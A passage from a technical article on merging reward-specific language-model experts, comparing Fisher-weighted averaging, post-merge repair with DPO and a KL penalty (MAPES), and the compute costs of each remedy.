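A model whose probabilities are close to an expert's does not necessarily perform as well as the expert. Across the seven classification experts, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its closeness to the corresponding expert averaged 0.77 when closeness was measured by KL divergence and 0.82 when it was measured by JS divergence. For detecting duplicate questions, the correlations were only 0.31 and 0.34.

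A developer would adapt the method to a rewarded soup by generating answers with the merged model and minimising Σ_i w_i KL(π‖π_i) on shared prompts. This selects the available merge with the highest J_w for the experts' implicit rewards. With two experts and one coefficient, the developer could simply evaluate the sum at a dozen values of λ.

### Weighting each parameter by its curvature

Fisher-weighted averaging goes further than one coefficient per layer. Touayouch and colleagues credit it to Matena and Raffel (2022). The usual version gives each parameter j its own weighted average,

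θ^j = Σ_i w_i F_i^j θ_i^j / Σ_i w_i F_i^j

where F_i^j is the Fisher information for that parameter at expert i. The merged model therefore stays closer to the expert whose probabilities are more sensitive to that parameter.

The formula follows from approximating each divergence near its expert as

KL(π_θ‖π_i) ≈ ½ Σ_j F_i^j (θ^j − θ_i^j)²

and minimising the weighted sum. It is the per-parameter rule from Rame and colleagues' Lemma 3, with Fisher information as the curvature. In Xie and colleagues' quadratic example, the corresponding curvature-weighted average is (2, −0.6), exactly the best parameters, so it removes the entire loss of 0.9.

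Real policies are not quadratic, and Fisher weighting can make the merged policy worse. If a network stores one logit for each of answers A, B and C in the three-answer example, plain averaging is exactly optimal. The Fisher information for answer k's logit is π(k)(1 − π(k)), which for A is 160/676 at the first expert and 25/676 at the second. Fisher weighting therefore gives the first expert 86% of the weight on A's logit and, by symmetry, the second expert 86% of the weight on B's. The merged policy is about (11, 11, 9)/31, and its gap of 0.117 is larger than the untrained reference's 0.078.

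The error comes from assuming that the local curvature holds all the way to the other expert. The second expert gives A a probability of only 4%, so small changes to A's logit barely affect its policy, but raising that logit enough to make A a common answer would change the policy greatly. Using the full Fisher matrices, which include interactions between logits, gives a gap of 0.164, so ignoring those interactions is not the main problem.

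Fisher weighting works best when differences in curvature persist between the experts. When the experts are very close, they have similar Fisher information in most directions, so the method changes little. Touayouch and colleagues also point out that estimating the Fisher information takes a lot of computation, that values near zero make the calculation unstable, and that the method adds scaling settings that need tuning.

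### Training the merged model further

More training may repair a model damaged by averaging. *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses this approach to combine four experts for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness.

One method assigns each pair of preferred and rejected answers to the value on which their scores differ most, then trains one low-rank adapter for each value with DPO. The merge keeps only the largest 20% of the changes in each adapter. For each parameter, it averages the remaining changes that have the same sign as their sum, giving more weight to changes that a separate gradient calculation associates with improving the value its adapter was trained for.

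After this merge, the KL divergence from every expert to the merged model rises sharply. Further training with DPO and an added penalty brings it down within a few hundred steps. The penalty is on the KL divergence from the experts' equally averaged logits to the merged model. Those averaged logits define the output mixture at equal weights, so the penalty trains the merged model to imitate output mixing.

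The scores below are means over five benchmarks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2 |
| One model trained with DPO on all the data | 42.3 |
| Equal parameter average, no repair | 46.4 |
| MAPES merge, no repair | 35.7 |
| MAPES merge, repaired with DPO alone | 46.4 |
| MAPES merge, repaired with DPO and the KL penalty | 49.0 |
| Task arithmetic merge, repaired with DPO and the KL penalty | 46.4 |

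The MAPES merge performs worse than the starting model, while an equal average of the same experts performs much better. The sharp rise in KL divergence is therefore evidence of damage from the MAPES merge. Kim and Lee do not report the divergence for the equal average, so their results don't show whether plain averaging causes a similar rise.

Repairing the MAPES merge with DPO only raises it to the level that the equal average reaches without repair. The KL penalty adds 2.6 points, mostly on the two instruction-following benchmarks. Kim and Lee emphasise its 3.3-point gain in honesty, but that corresponds to two of the benchmark's 61 questions. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, was 34.0% with DPO alone, 31.4% with the penalty at half strength and 39.9% at full strength. Because accuracy did not rise steadily with the penalty, the size of the penalty's benefit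 is uncertain.

The final model still beats the equal average by 2.7 points, but it also receives more training. A direct test of whether training can repair the equal average would give it the same extra training, with and without the KL penalty. Changing the average's coefficients would probably not close the gap. When Kim and Lee gave one expert a coefficient of 0.4 and the others 0.2, the mean over four benchmarks ranged from 51.1 to 53.7, depending on which expert got the larger coefficient. The mean was 53.4 with equal coefficients and 56.3 with MAPES.

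Kim and Lee also use the experts' gradients to argue that one coefficient per expert is too simple. For 71% of the parameters they examined, the gradients for the four values did not all have the same sign. Four random signs would disagree 87.5% of the time, and every pair of gradients had a positive cosine similarity, so the values were less opposed than the 71% suggests. Disagreement in sign also doesn't show that the experts need separate coefficients for each parameter. Under the quadratic model, if both experts' rewards have equal curvature, one coefficient per expert is still optimal even when their updates point in opposite directions. The more relevant evidence is the ablation, in which replacing MAPES's per-parameter weighting with uniform weighting, while keeping the repair, lowered the mean score from 49.0 to 47.3.

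### What the remedies cost

The table compares the costs for two rewards. "New weights" describes what a developer must do when a user asks for a different compromise.

| Method | Training runs | Other work | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soup | 2 | None required | Average again |
| Backbones | 2 | Short runs to choose b | Invert the matrix and average again |
| Adding a mixed-reward model | 3 | None required | Average again |
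| Training on averages | 1 joint run | Sample reward weights during training | Average again |
| Fitting coefficients to outputs | 2 | Generate answers and fit | Fit again, or interpolate between earlier fits |
| Fisher weighting | 2 | Estimate Fisher information once | Average again |
| Repair after merging | 2, plus repair | More training data or reused data | Repair again |

Fitting coefficients can take little data. DivMerge's main experiments used 200 or 400 example inputs without correct answers, and as few as 25 were enough to beat merges that used no data. Repair takes more compute. On Qwen2.5-7B, Kim and Lee spent 28.0 GPU-hours training the four experts and 10.9 on repair, an increase of 39%. Their finished model accepts target scores in its prompt, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee precise control. Repairing a separate model for each of many reward weights would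 lose most of the compute savings that make soups attractive.

The methods also differ in how easily a developer can add another reward. An ordinary soup needs one new expert. The backbone method can also keep its existing models and add a new backbone, which only has to make the enlarged matrix invertible, not circulant. Joint training is harder to extend because the existing parameters were never trained to be mixed with the new ones.
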